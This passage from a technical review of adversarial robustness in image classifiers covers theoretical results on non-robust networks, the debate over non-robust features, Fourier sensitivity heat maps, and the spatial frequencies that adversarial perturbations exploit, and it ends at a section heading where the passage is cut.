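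On the stacked images, by contrast, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from about 0% to at least 98%, and the networks still used only the digit. Standard training had therefore found a fragile way to read the digit even though a robust one existed. The photograph could hardly have helped make the networks robust, because 0.3 is almost ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

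### Small weights and missing thresholds

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists and every feature is equally simple. The proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). The training examples have length √d, where d is the input dimension, and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

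Earlier work had shown that, once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training moves its weights towards a solution of

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i,

where θ contains all the weights and N(xᵢ) is the network's score. (Strictly, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum and may not be one.) Training therefore favours small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, this maximizes the distance to the decision boundary, but for a network it may not.

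Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with two networks of the same size and 10,000 examples, each with d = 10,000 coordinates. Each example has a different coordinate equal to 100 and the rest equal to 0. Half the examples are labelled 1 and half −1. Each network has one unit per example, and it adds the unit's output if that example's label is 1 and subtracts it if the label is −1.

- In the robust network, unit j computes ReLU(xⱼ/50 − 1). It stays at zero until its coordinate passes 50, so changing any label takes a perturbation of length 50.
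- In the fragile network, unit j computes ReLU(xⱼ/100). With no threshold, a unit responds to any positive input. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the other class changes the score from 1 to −1. This perturbation has a length of only 2.8.

Both networks give every training example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. The fragile network has smaller weights and no thresholds, so it is the better solution by the criterion above.

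By the theorem, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions has this weakness. The vulnerable direction is the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. If the classes are reasonably balanced, a perturbation along this direction of length of order √(d/m), for m examples, changes the network's classification of every training example. A robust network with m units could withstand perturbations of order √d.

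The proof uses the fact that, in such a solution, each unit's weights are a linear combination of training examples. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, moving along the common direction, against the correct label, raises the inputs of the units that oppose the label without raising the input of any unit that supports it. The first part of the perturbation brings the silent opposing units to the point of responding, and the rest makes their combined output large enough to reverse the sign of the score.

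The theorem holds for networks of any width, and networks with 100 to 8,000 units were about equally fragile in the experiments. But it strictly limits the number of examples, m. It requires m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where d is the number of input dimensions and p is the largest absolute inner product between two examples. For random points with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that allows only about eight examples. An extension covers larger datasets if the examples with a score of exactly 1 meet the condition. In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, at least 92% had scores close to the minimum, and a single small perturbation flipped the network's predictions on all of those. But the examples were random points with random labels, and the experiments tested robustness only on the training set.

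### Why an average is easier to disturb

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identified what gradient descent learns when each class contains several clusters. Suppose there are four clusters per class, and each cluster's centre has one coordinate equal to 10 and the other seven equal to 0. One network averages the features of each class. Up to a constant factor, its score is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − ReLU(x₅ + x₆ + x₇ + x₈).

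An image at the first centre has a score of 10. The score falls to zero if the adversary lowers each of the first four coordinates by 1.25 and raises each of the last four by 1.25, a perturbation of length about 3.5.

Another network has a separate unit for each cluster, and each unit responds only when its coordinate exceeds 5. To fool this network, the adversary has to lower the first coordinate by 5 or raise another one past 5, so the shortest successful perturbation has length 5. With 100 clusters, a perturbation of length 1 fools the averaging network, while the one with separate units still withstands anything shorter than 5. Averaging counts the coordinates of all the clusters, including those the image doesn't belong to, so the adversary can fool the network by making a small change to each.

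Li, Pan and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small initial weights finds the averaging network. The labels give only the class, so the loss doesn't favour units that distinguish between clusters. With k clusters, perturbations of order √(d/k) then make the network misclassify almost every image, though a network robust to perturbations of order √d exists. If each training label also identifies the cluster, gradient descent learns separate features and achieves robustness of order √d. Detailed labels don't guarantee this result, because some averaging networks also fit them almost perfectly.

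The proof assumes that the cluster centres are perpendicular and that the data have a dimension of at least order k¹⁰ for k clusters. For ten clusters, that is far more than the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. Li, Pan and colleagues also ran experiments on real images. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a network. The new weights lined up about equally with the average features of all five classes in a group, whereas training with ten labels produced separate features. ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on ten labels also resisted PGD better on the two-group task than networks trained on two.

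This seems to contradict Qian and colleagues, who found that fewer labels made networks more robust. However, they used adversarial training, while Li, Pan and colleagues used standard training. Detailed labels may help in standard training by preventing averaging, and help less in adversarial training because it already penalizes fragile features. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

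*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people can't see. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still correlates after an adversary perturbs the images. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using useful features that are not robust.

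To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed it slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, and gave it that class as its label. In one version, all images from the same class got the same new label, so every cat might be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with the correct labels.

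In the fixed version, a network that learned only the visible content would call every cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) cites the original accuracy as 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. This is strong evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the labels of real photographs. Fine, high-frequency detail is one candidate, but the result doesn't identify the patterns or show that they are simpler than the visible ones.

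One objection, associated with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that the new network might only be copying the old one through its labels, which is called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't simply be recovering the old one's weights. They also said their hypothesis predicts that the new network would copy the old one's useful features.

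### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran's reply shows that some adversarial perturbations contain no such patterns. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while requiring that ten others still classify the image correctly, then repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations. In the table, "shifted labels" means the correct answer is the next class in the list, as in the altered training set.

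| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | New training, true labels | New training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a network trained on the perturbed images learned their visible content. Even with ordinary PGD, a network trained on the ℓ∞ version learned the visible content better than the hidden patterns, so the result of the original experiment depends on the attack.

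Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer between networks, as expected if transfer comes from shared features. Both sides' experiments support the conclusion that networks have some weaknesses in common and others specific to a single network, and fixing the specific ones would leave the shared ones in place.

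Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They built images containing only the features a standard classifier uses and trained networks on them in several ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary training with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it reached on the original images. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize altered versions of the same image without labels, reached only 7.4%. With images built from a robust classifier's features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%.

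The non-robust features are therefore useful for fewer kinds of training, perhaps because they came from a classifier trained with labels. This doesn't undo the earlier result, because they still predict the labels of unmodified images. The second finding is a more serious problem for the earlier work. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that standard training on images with only robust features gives a robust network, but Li, Wang and colleagues found that such networks had limited robustness under AutoAttack.

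### Memorizing wrong labels

Nakkiran also constructed a task where the simple solution is robust but further training removes that robustness. Each image is either all black or all white, with a little noise around pixel values of −1 or 1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can identify the colour under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.9. After one pass through 10,000 images, a ResNet-18 was robust too. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.

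Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in general in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* "Benign overfitting" means that a network memorizes wrong labels and still classifies new images accurately. Suppose a network has memorized an image of a cat with the label "dog". An adversary can turn any other cat image into the memorized one if the distance between them is within the perturbation budget. Now suppose the images form 100 equally common small clusters, and 1% of labels are wrong. In a training set of 100,000 images, each cluster has about ten wrong labels, so almost every new image is close to a mislabelled one. Standard accuracy can remain high if the network gives the wrong answer only very near the mislabelled images.

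In this setting, more data makes the network less robust because it adds more wrong labels to memorize. Taken literally, this mechanism probably explains little about CIFAR-10, because the classes there are so far apart. However, Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and robustly trained networks did not fit some of them. Removing wrong labels was not enough to make standard networks robust.

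Sanyal and colleagues suggest that poor representations cause much of the remaining problem. A representation is the numbers that a network computes from an image before classifying it. Standard training produced simpler decision boundaries than adversarial training, but a robust classifier might not need a complicated boundary if the representation were better. In Construction 1, for example, rounding the pixels is enough. They demonstrate this effect with constructed examples, and only conjecture that it explains what happens with photographs.

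### When more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use from the size of its training set. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost is

bits to describe the model + N × average bits needed per label,

where N is the number of training examples. A simple model is cheap to describe but may predict the labels poorly, which costs more bits for every additional example. In practice, they estimate the cost of describing a model from how many examples a network needs to learn it, so "simple" here means quick to learn.

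Suppose a network can use a shortcut, a reliable feature or a complex cue that works only in the training environment:

| Model | Bits to describe it | Bits per label | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | below 4,500 |
| Reliable feature | 1,000 | 0.3 | 4,500 to 90,000 |
| Complex, unreliable cue | 10,000 | 0.2 | above 90,000 |

More data first rules out the shortcut and later makes the complex, unreliable cue worth learning. Marty and colleagues tested these two changes separately on altered MNIST digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The shortcut was the digit's colour, and the complex cue was a set of watermark patterns that the network had to memorize. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

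This account could also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a linear feature that predicted only 95% of labels. The feature is uninformative for 10% of the examples, which adds about 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits for the 40,000 training examples. If the slab features took more than 4,000 extra bits to describe, the linear feature gave the shorter total description. The networks might have switched to the slab features on a larger dataset, but nobody has tested this.

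In Marty and colleagues' experiments, a "robust" model is one that keeps working when colours or watermarks change. They did not test their networks against adversarial perturbations, and a network that uses the shape of a digit can still do so in a fragile way, as the stacked images showed.

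## How does sensitivity vary with spatial frequency, and how does training change it?

Adding a wave pattern to the input images causes a standard CIFAR-10 network to make many errors at all but the lowest spatial frequencies. Training on noisy or adversarially perturbed images greatly reduces the errors at high frequencies but somewhat increases them at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues reported this in 2019, using a plot they named the Fourier heat map.

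They wanted to explain why some training methods help against some image corruptions but hurt against others. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) had tested networks on common corruptions, which are non-adversarial changes such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, both helped against noise and blur but made networks much worse at handling fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast reduction, a standard network was 85.7% accurate, while the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released was 55.3% accurate.

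### Photographs with most frequencies removed

Low and high spatial frequencies each contain enough information to classify many photographs. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy was above 30%. When they kept only high frequencies, accuracy was about 50%, although people could hardly see anything in the images until the researchers rescaled the pixel values. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

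Fine detail therefore predicts the label. Yin and colleagues thought these nearly invisible patterns were probably related to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had found. However, the experiment shows only what a network can learn when the other frequencies are missing, so a network trained on complete photographs might use the same detail a lot or hardly at all.

### Computing one entry of a heat map

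To measure sensitivity to one frequency, Yin and colleagues add a single wave to each test image X:

X + rvU.

Here U is a wave pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 1, v sets the norm of the perturbation, and r is randomly 1 or −1. The Fourier transform of U is zero except at the chosen frequency and its mirror image.

A wave with four cycles across a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image and none down it has v = 4.

1. The pattern is U(m, n) = (√2/32) · cos(2π · 4n/32), where n is the column. The factor √2/32 gives it a norm of 1.
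2. Multiplying by 4 gives columns with the values 0.18, 0.125, 0, −0.125, −0.18, −0.125, 0 and 0.125, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The sequence repeats every eight columns.
3. Each colour channel gets the pattern independently. If all three signs agree, the image gains grey stripes, and otherwise the stripes are coloured.
4. The network classifies 1,000 perturbed test images. If it gets 600 wrong, the heat map's entry for this frequency is 60%.

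Doing this for every frequency fills a 32 × 32 grid, with the lowest frequency at the centre. Entries opposite each other across the centre use the same wave, so only 514 of the 1,024 are distinct. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used a norm of 15.7 and plotted the 63 × 63 square centred on the lowest frequency.

In September 2018, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) had already published a heat map with one entry per frequency in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, which Yin and colleagues cite as concurrent work. Tsuzuku and Sato's entries give the share of predictions that change, whether or not the original prediction was right, and their plots have the highest frequencies at the centre. Researchers still use such plots. For example, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, applied them to networks from which they had deleted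 80–90% of the weights.

### Large waves and small attacks

The perturbations in a heat map are much larger than the usual adversarial ones. If each colour channel gets a wave of norm 4, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is 4/32, or 0.125 of the full range. If the norm of 4 covers all three channels together, the root-mean-square change is 4/√3072, or 0.072. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale limits each change to 0.031.

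A heat map also measures average error. The wave depends on neither the image nor the network, and only its sign varies. An adversary could adjust the wave's position and colours, and mix frequencies, to suit each image. As with random noise, a low error in the heat map therefore does not guarantee robustness to adversarial perturbations at that frequency.

Ford and colleagues give a formula that relates the two kinds of error. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ fools a linear classifier on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the distance to the nearest error is

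d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 away. The networks they tested roughly followed this formula, so frequent errors under large random noise are a reason to expect small adversarial perturbations as well.

A single wave can change far more of a classifier's predictions than random noise can. Tsuzuku and Sato found that, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255 on CIFAR-10, random noise changed 8.1% of a Wide ResNet's predictions, while the most damaging wave, applied to every image, changed 82.3%. Yin and colleagues found that some waves with a norm of 24 lowered ImageNet accuracy below 10%, though people could still recognize the photographs. An attacker can use such a wave without access to the network's weights.

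### How noise and adversarial training change the map

The standard network in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments had high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports a similar test of a ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 94.9% on clean images, but when waves with a norm of 4 were added to the images, its accuracy averaged 31.5% across all frequencies.

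In Yin and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies. But the region of low error around the centre of the map shrank, so both networks did worse than the standard one at the very lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise augmentation had the same two effects on ImageNet.

To check this with more than one wave at a time, Yin and colleagues tested the networks on filtered random noise with a fixed norm of 8. When the noise contained only the nine entries around the lowest frequency, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. With high-frequency noise, the other two did much better than the standard network.

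They also trained networks with a filter in front, which directly controls the frequencies a network can use. A low-pass filter of bandwidth 15 raised accuracy on images with Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3% but lowered it on foggy images from 90.0% to 81.9%. A high-pass filter of bandwidth 31, which removes only the 63 entries with zero frequency in at least one direction, lowered accuracy under shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) from 67.7% to 53.7%. On foggy images, it lowered accuracy only from 90.0% to 88.1%. On ImageNet, a similar high-pass filter raised accuracy on foggy images from 57.2% to 64.6%. These experiments are stronger evidence for the frequency explanation than the heat maps, because training on noise may also change a network in ways unrelated to frequency.

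### The trade-off on common corruptions

To classify the corruptions by frequency, Yin and colleagues looked at the change each one makes, C(X) − X, where C(X) is the corrupted image. They passed this change through a high-pass filter H of bandwidth 27 and calculated

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

the share of the change's energy that the filter keeps. Noise has a high share. So do many kinds of blur, because they remove fine detail and the change consists of the missing detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Across the corruptions, a higher share generally went with a larger gain, or a smaller loss, from noise or adversarial training.

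The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with common corruptions at five levels of severity. The last column is the mean corruption error (lower is better). AutoAugment applies a varied mixture of image transformations during training.

| Training | Unmodified images | Fog | Low contrast | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
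| Standard | 96.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 92.3% | 79.1% | 98 |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 78.3% | 88.4% | 64 |

A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore high frequencies, because the noise makes them unreliable. Natural images have little energy at these frequencies, so even weak noise can mask the signal. The network then relies more on low frequencies and loses accuracy when fog or low contrast changes them.

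Yin and colleagues calculate the mean corruption error by dividing a network's error rate on each corruption by the standard network's, averaging these ratios over all 15 corruptions and multiplying by 100. This measure can rank networks differently from average accuracy. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77.3% to 81.0%, yet the adversarially trained network's mean corruption error is 108, worse than the standard network's 100. Its error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0% on brightened images, a ratio of 2.6, and from 10.0% to 27.4% on foggy images, a ratio of 2.7. Without these two corruptions, its mean corruption error would be about 84.

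Some of adversarial training's apparent losses come from its lower accuracy on unmodified images. Brightening lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points from its level on unmodified images. Low contrast lowers it by 10 points, compared with 14 for the standard network. Fog is better evidence of a low-frequency weakness, since it lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 15 points and the standard network's by only 6. The network trained with Gaussian noise augmentation has the clearest weakness, losing 22 points on fog and 37 on low contrast.

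The comparison also depends on which standard network is used. Ford and colleagues' standard network was 85.7% accurate at the most severe contrast reduction, while Yin and colleagues' averaged only 82.3% over all five severities.

### Smaller training perturbations

The high mean corruption error of adversarial training also depends on the perturbation budget. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with several budgets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with standard training, 73.8% with adversarial training at an ε of 8/255, and 82.7% at an ε of 1/255. A large budget lowers accuracy on unmodified images, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones.

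*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also found that small budgets worked best, including for the Wide ResNet architecture Yin and colleagues used. The benefit may be specific to small images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best budget Kireev and colleagues tried raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

The low-frequency weakness remained with a smaller budget. Kireev and colleagues found losses on fog and contrast for every method they compared, even though adversarial training improved the average for weather corruptions, which include fog, and for digital corruptions, which include contrast.

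They also found that adding Gaussian noise with a higher standard deviation to half the training images, instead of adding noise to all of them, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation almost always has nearly the same norm, so a network trained only on such noise can do well at that norm and worse at smaller ones. Yin and colleagues varied the standard deviation at random during training, which probably avoided most of this problem.

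### Training on more varied changes

Training can avoid the trade-off between frequencies. AutoAugment raised accuracy on every corruption in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test except pixelation, even though its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on unmodified images. Yin and colleagues first removed its brightness and contrast operations, because the test includes those corruptions. They attribute the result to the variety of the transformations. A mixture leaves a network fewer unreliable cues to depend on than noise does, because noise teaches it to ignore only one kind of change.

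On ImageNet, training with AutoAugment gave an average accuracy of 58.8% over twelve corruptions, compared with 50.9% for standard training and 57.4% for Gaussian noise augmentation. Yin and colleagues measured this without first saving the corrupted images as JPEG files, which can greatly reduce accuracy. Ford and colleagues had found that a network trained on noise was 57% accurate under the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on the published JPEG versions, which look almost the same to people.

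It is unclear how far AutoAugment's advantage extends to other changes. Kireev and colleagues warn that augmentation methods may overlap with the corruptions used to test them, and removing two operations may not remove all the overlap. AutoAugment also increased the error rate at some frequencies in the heat map. *FastDINOv2* (2025) found a similar pattern with another training method, whose first stage encourages a network to learn coarse image content. Errors fell over much of the spectrum but rose in the middle-to-high range.

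None of these corruption tests measures robust accuracy.

### Why training on fog noise made fog harder

If frequency alone determined which corruptions a network could handle, training on noise with fog's frequencies should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding "fog noise", a random mixture of all the waves,

Σ N(0, σᵢⱼ²) · Uᵢⱼ.

Each wave Uᵢⱼ gets a random strength with mean zero, and the researchers set σᵢⱼ to match the wave's typical strength in the change that fog makes to an image. The resulting network was more robust to low-frequency waves, as measured by the heat map, but it did worse on actual fog at every severity.

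| Fog severity | Standard training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

A power spectrum gives the average strength of each wave in a change. It leaves out the positions of the waves, which determine whether they combine into a smooth haze or scattered blotches. It also leaves out how the change depends on the image.

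Reduced contrast shows why it matters whether a corruption depends on the image. Halving an image's contrast halves the strength of every wave in it except the constant one. Random noise with the same spectrum as this change is as likely to strengthen each wave as to weaken it, so a network could learn to tolerate the noise without learning to recognize a low-contrast image. Fog also reduces contrast, so fog noise imitates only part of fog's effect. The waves in a heat map don't depend on the image either, which may be why training on fog noise helped with them.

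Yin and colleagues suggest another explanation. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network loses much more by ignoring those than by ignoring high frequencies, which it can do with little harm. Consistent with this, accuracy on filtered ImageNet photographs fell much faster as the researchers removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones. This could explain why training on low-frequency noise generally works poorly, and the loss of about five points even in the mildest fog is consistent with it. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

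Training on other corruptions also barely improves accuracy on fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on the other corruptions and tested it on fog, its accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 90.0% for the standard network. The same procedure raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 82.3% to 90.2%.

### The spectra of PGD perturbations

Adversarial training also changes the perturbations that PGD finds. Yin and colleagues attacked each test image and averaged the Fourier spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. The perturbations were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies for the standard network, but concentrated at low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, much as natural images are.

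Like Gaussian noise, a perturbation with its energy spread evenly across frequencies is high-frequency relative to natural images. On a CIFAR-10 image, a low-pass filter of bandwidth 15 keeps 225 of the 1,024 frequency components, so it would remove 78% of the energy of a perfectly even perturbation.

Several researchers had proposed JPEG compression as a defence, assuming that attackers need the high frequencies it removes. Yin and colleagues argue that this should not work, because standard networks make many errors under waves of most frequencies, including fairly low ones. An adversary limited to low frequencies should therefore still find successful perturbations. The average spectrum of one attack's perturbations does not show which part of a perturbation caused the error, or whether another attack could succeed with different frequencies.

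The low-frequency perturbations may also explain why, in adversarially trained networks, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels often resembles recognizable parts of objects. Yin and colleagues note that a method for visualizing what networks have learned produces clearer pictures by favouring low frequencies, and suggest that adversarial training has a similar effect on gradients.

### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

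Krishnamachari and colleagues measure frequency sensitivity without adding any waves. Their measure, Fourier sensitivity, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the effect of very small changes to each pixel. The calculation for one image has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and average it over the three colour channels.
2. Take its Fourier transform and square the size of each entry, which gives the power P(u, v).
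3. Group the entries into rings around the zero frequency. Ring k contains the entries whose distance from the centre rounds to k.
4. Divide the total power in each ring by the total power in all rings, leaving out the zero frequency.

The result for ring k is

Pₖ = Σ P(u, v) over ring k / Σ P(u, v) over all rings.

Krishnamachari and colleagues then average these shares over 1,000 images. The method works because a suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles. Transforming the gradient therefore gives the gradient with respect to the strength of each wave, without testing the waves one at a time.

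The CIFAR-10 results broadly agree with the heat maps. Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies and adversarially trained ones to low frequencies. Networks trained on severely noisy or blurred images also became more sensitive to low frequencies. The pattern for standard networks did not hold across all datasets and architectures.

The two measures can still disagree, because Fourier sensitivity gives only each frequency's share of the total sensitivity. If training made a network ten times less sensitive at every frequency, the shares would stay the same, but the errors in a heat map would fall. This may explain why Krishnamachari and colleagues found that Gaussian noise augmentation shifted sensitivity only slightly towards low frequencies, while Yin and colleagues found a large drop in high-frequency errors. Differences in the networks and the training noise may also have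 contributed.

A heat map can also show effects that a gradient does not. The gradient describes the network's response only very close to an image, but adding a wave with a norm of 4 may move the image far enough that the slope of the response changes several times. For small adversarial perturbations, the gradient is often more relevant.

Leaving out the zero frequency, which represents overall brightness, can hide an important change. Adversarial training made the four-pixel classifier robust by moving 16% of its weights' energy from the checkerboard pattern to overall brightness. Because the measure omits brightness, the checkerboard's share is 100% both before and after training. In a larger image, the zero frequency is one of many entries, so omitting it usually matters less. Averaging the colour channels can also hide sensitivity, because opposite gradients in two channels cancel.

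A ring's share also depends on how many entries it contains. Ring 1 contains eight and ring 10 contains about 60, so a gradient with equal power at every frequency would give ring 10 a much larger share. A peak at high frequencies can mean that each high-frequency wave has a large effect, or just that the high-frequency rings contain more waves.

Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of PGD perturbations closely matched each network's Fourier sensitivity. This is expected because PGD follows the same gradient used to compute Fourier sensitivity, so the match is not independent evidence that the measure predicts vulnerability.

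A more independent test uses *contrast sensitivity*, a measure from research on human vision of how faint a pattern of a given frequency can be before an observer fails to detect it. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured it in two models that process both images and text, then added equally strong noise in different frequency bands to images the models had to classify. Accuracy fell most where contrast sensitivity was highest. The noise was random and unrelated to the images, although the paper calls it adversarial. The result therefore shows that contrast sensitivity can predict which frequencies of random noise will harm a model most, but not whether it also predicts the frequencies an adversary would choose.

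## Which frequencies do adversarial perturbations exploit?

Adversarial perturbations can exploit low, middle or high spatial frequencies, depending on the network, its training data and the limits on the attack. Unrestricted attacks on standard convolutional networks rely mostly on middle and high frequencies, but attacks that use only low frequencies often succeed too. Some studies that seem to disagree have measured different things.

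### Energy, success and cause

Researchers have asked which frequencies contain most of an unrestricted perturbation's energy, whether an attack limited to one frequency band succeeds, and which frequencies in a finished perturbation cause the error. The frequencies identified can differ across the three questions, even for a linear classifier.

Suppose the classifier gives an image a score of 2 and changes its answer if the score falls below zero. The low-frequency part of its weights has an ℓ2 norm of 3, and the high-frequency part has a norm of 4. The two parts are perpendicular, so the full weight vector has a norm of 5. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the strongest perturbation points directly opposite the weight vector, with 36% of its energy at low frequencies and 64% at high frequencies.

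| Perturbation | Fall in the score | Changes the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 5 | yes |
| Low frequencies only, full budget | 3 | yes |
| High frequencies only, full budget | 4 | yes |
| Unrestricted, then high frequencies removed | 1.8 | no |
| Unrestricted, then low frequencies removed | 3.2 | yes |

The unrestricted attack puts most of its energy into high frequencies, and only the high-frequency part of its perturbation is strong enough to cause the error alone. Yet band-limited attacks succeed at both low and high frequencies. The low-frequency part of the unrestricted perturbation has less effect than a low-frequency attack because most of the budget goes to high frequencies. Filtering finished perturbations can therefore miss a weakness that a band-limited attack would find.

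### How the attack shapes its own spectrum

The norm affects how a perturbation's energy is distributed. Under an ℓ2 budget, the strongest attack on a linear score changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it uses only the signs of the weights, as in the four-pixel example. A pixel with almost no weight changes as much as an important one, so some of the perturbation's energy hardly affects the score.

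Taking signs also spreads energy across frequencies. Consider a row of eight pixels that contains one cycle of a smooth wave:

(0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92, −0.92, −0.38, 0.38, 0.92).

Taking the signs of a one-cycle wave on eight pixels gives (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1), which has 15% of its energy at three cycles. Energy can also move to a lower frequency, since taking the signs of a three-cycle wave on the same pixels puts 15% of the energy at one cycle. An ℓ∞ attack that selects a frequency band and then takes signs therefore doesn't stay entirely within that band.

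Filtering after taking signs removes the leak but can make the perturbation exceed its budget. If a filter keeps only the one-cycle part of the hard-edged wave, the peak rises by 21%. The attacker then has to shrink the perturbation or clip the peaks, and clipping spreads energy to other frequencies again.

An ℓ∞ budget also allows some patterns more energy than others. A checkerboard of single pixels changes every pixel by the full ε, which gives it about twice the energy of a smooth wave with a peak of ε.

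The frequencies that perturbations exploit also depend on the search algorithm. According to RBC Borealis, a research institute, common attack algorithms find high-frequency perturbations almost exclusively, though other successful ones may exist.

Measuring a perturbation relative to the image may give yet another answer. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelet packets, which repeatedly split an image into a coarse and a fine part. After one round of splitting, the fine band had changed more than the coarse one. After three rounds, they used cosine similarity to compare clean and attacked images within each of the eight resulting bands. The largest changes were in bands formed by taking the finer part of a coarser band, and the finest band ranked third.

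Low similarity in a band can result from a weak image signal as well as a strong perturbation. If the image has strength A in a band and an unrelated perturbation has strength p, the similarity is about A/√(A² + p²). With p = 1, this is 0.995 when A is 10 and 0.71 when A is 1, so the same perturbation lowers similarity much more where the image has little energy. Zhang and colleagues also built an attack that combined the coarsest band with two of the most altered ones, and reported an average success rate of 99%. This shows that the combination is useful to an attacker, but not that ordinary perturbations have most of their energy in those bands.

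### Early low-frequency attacks

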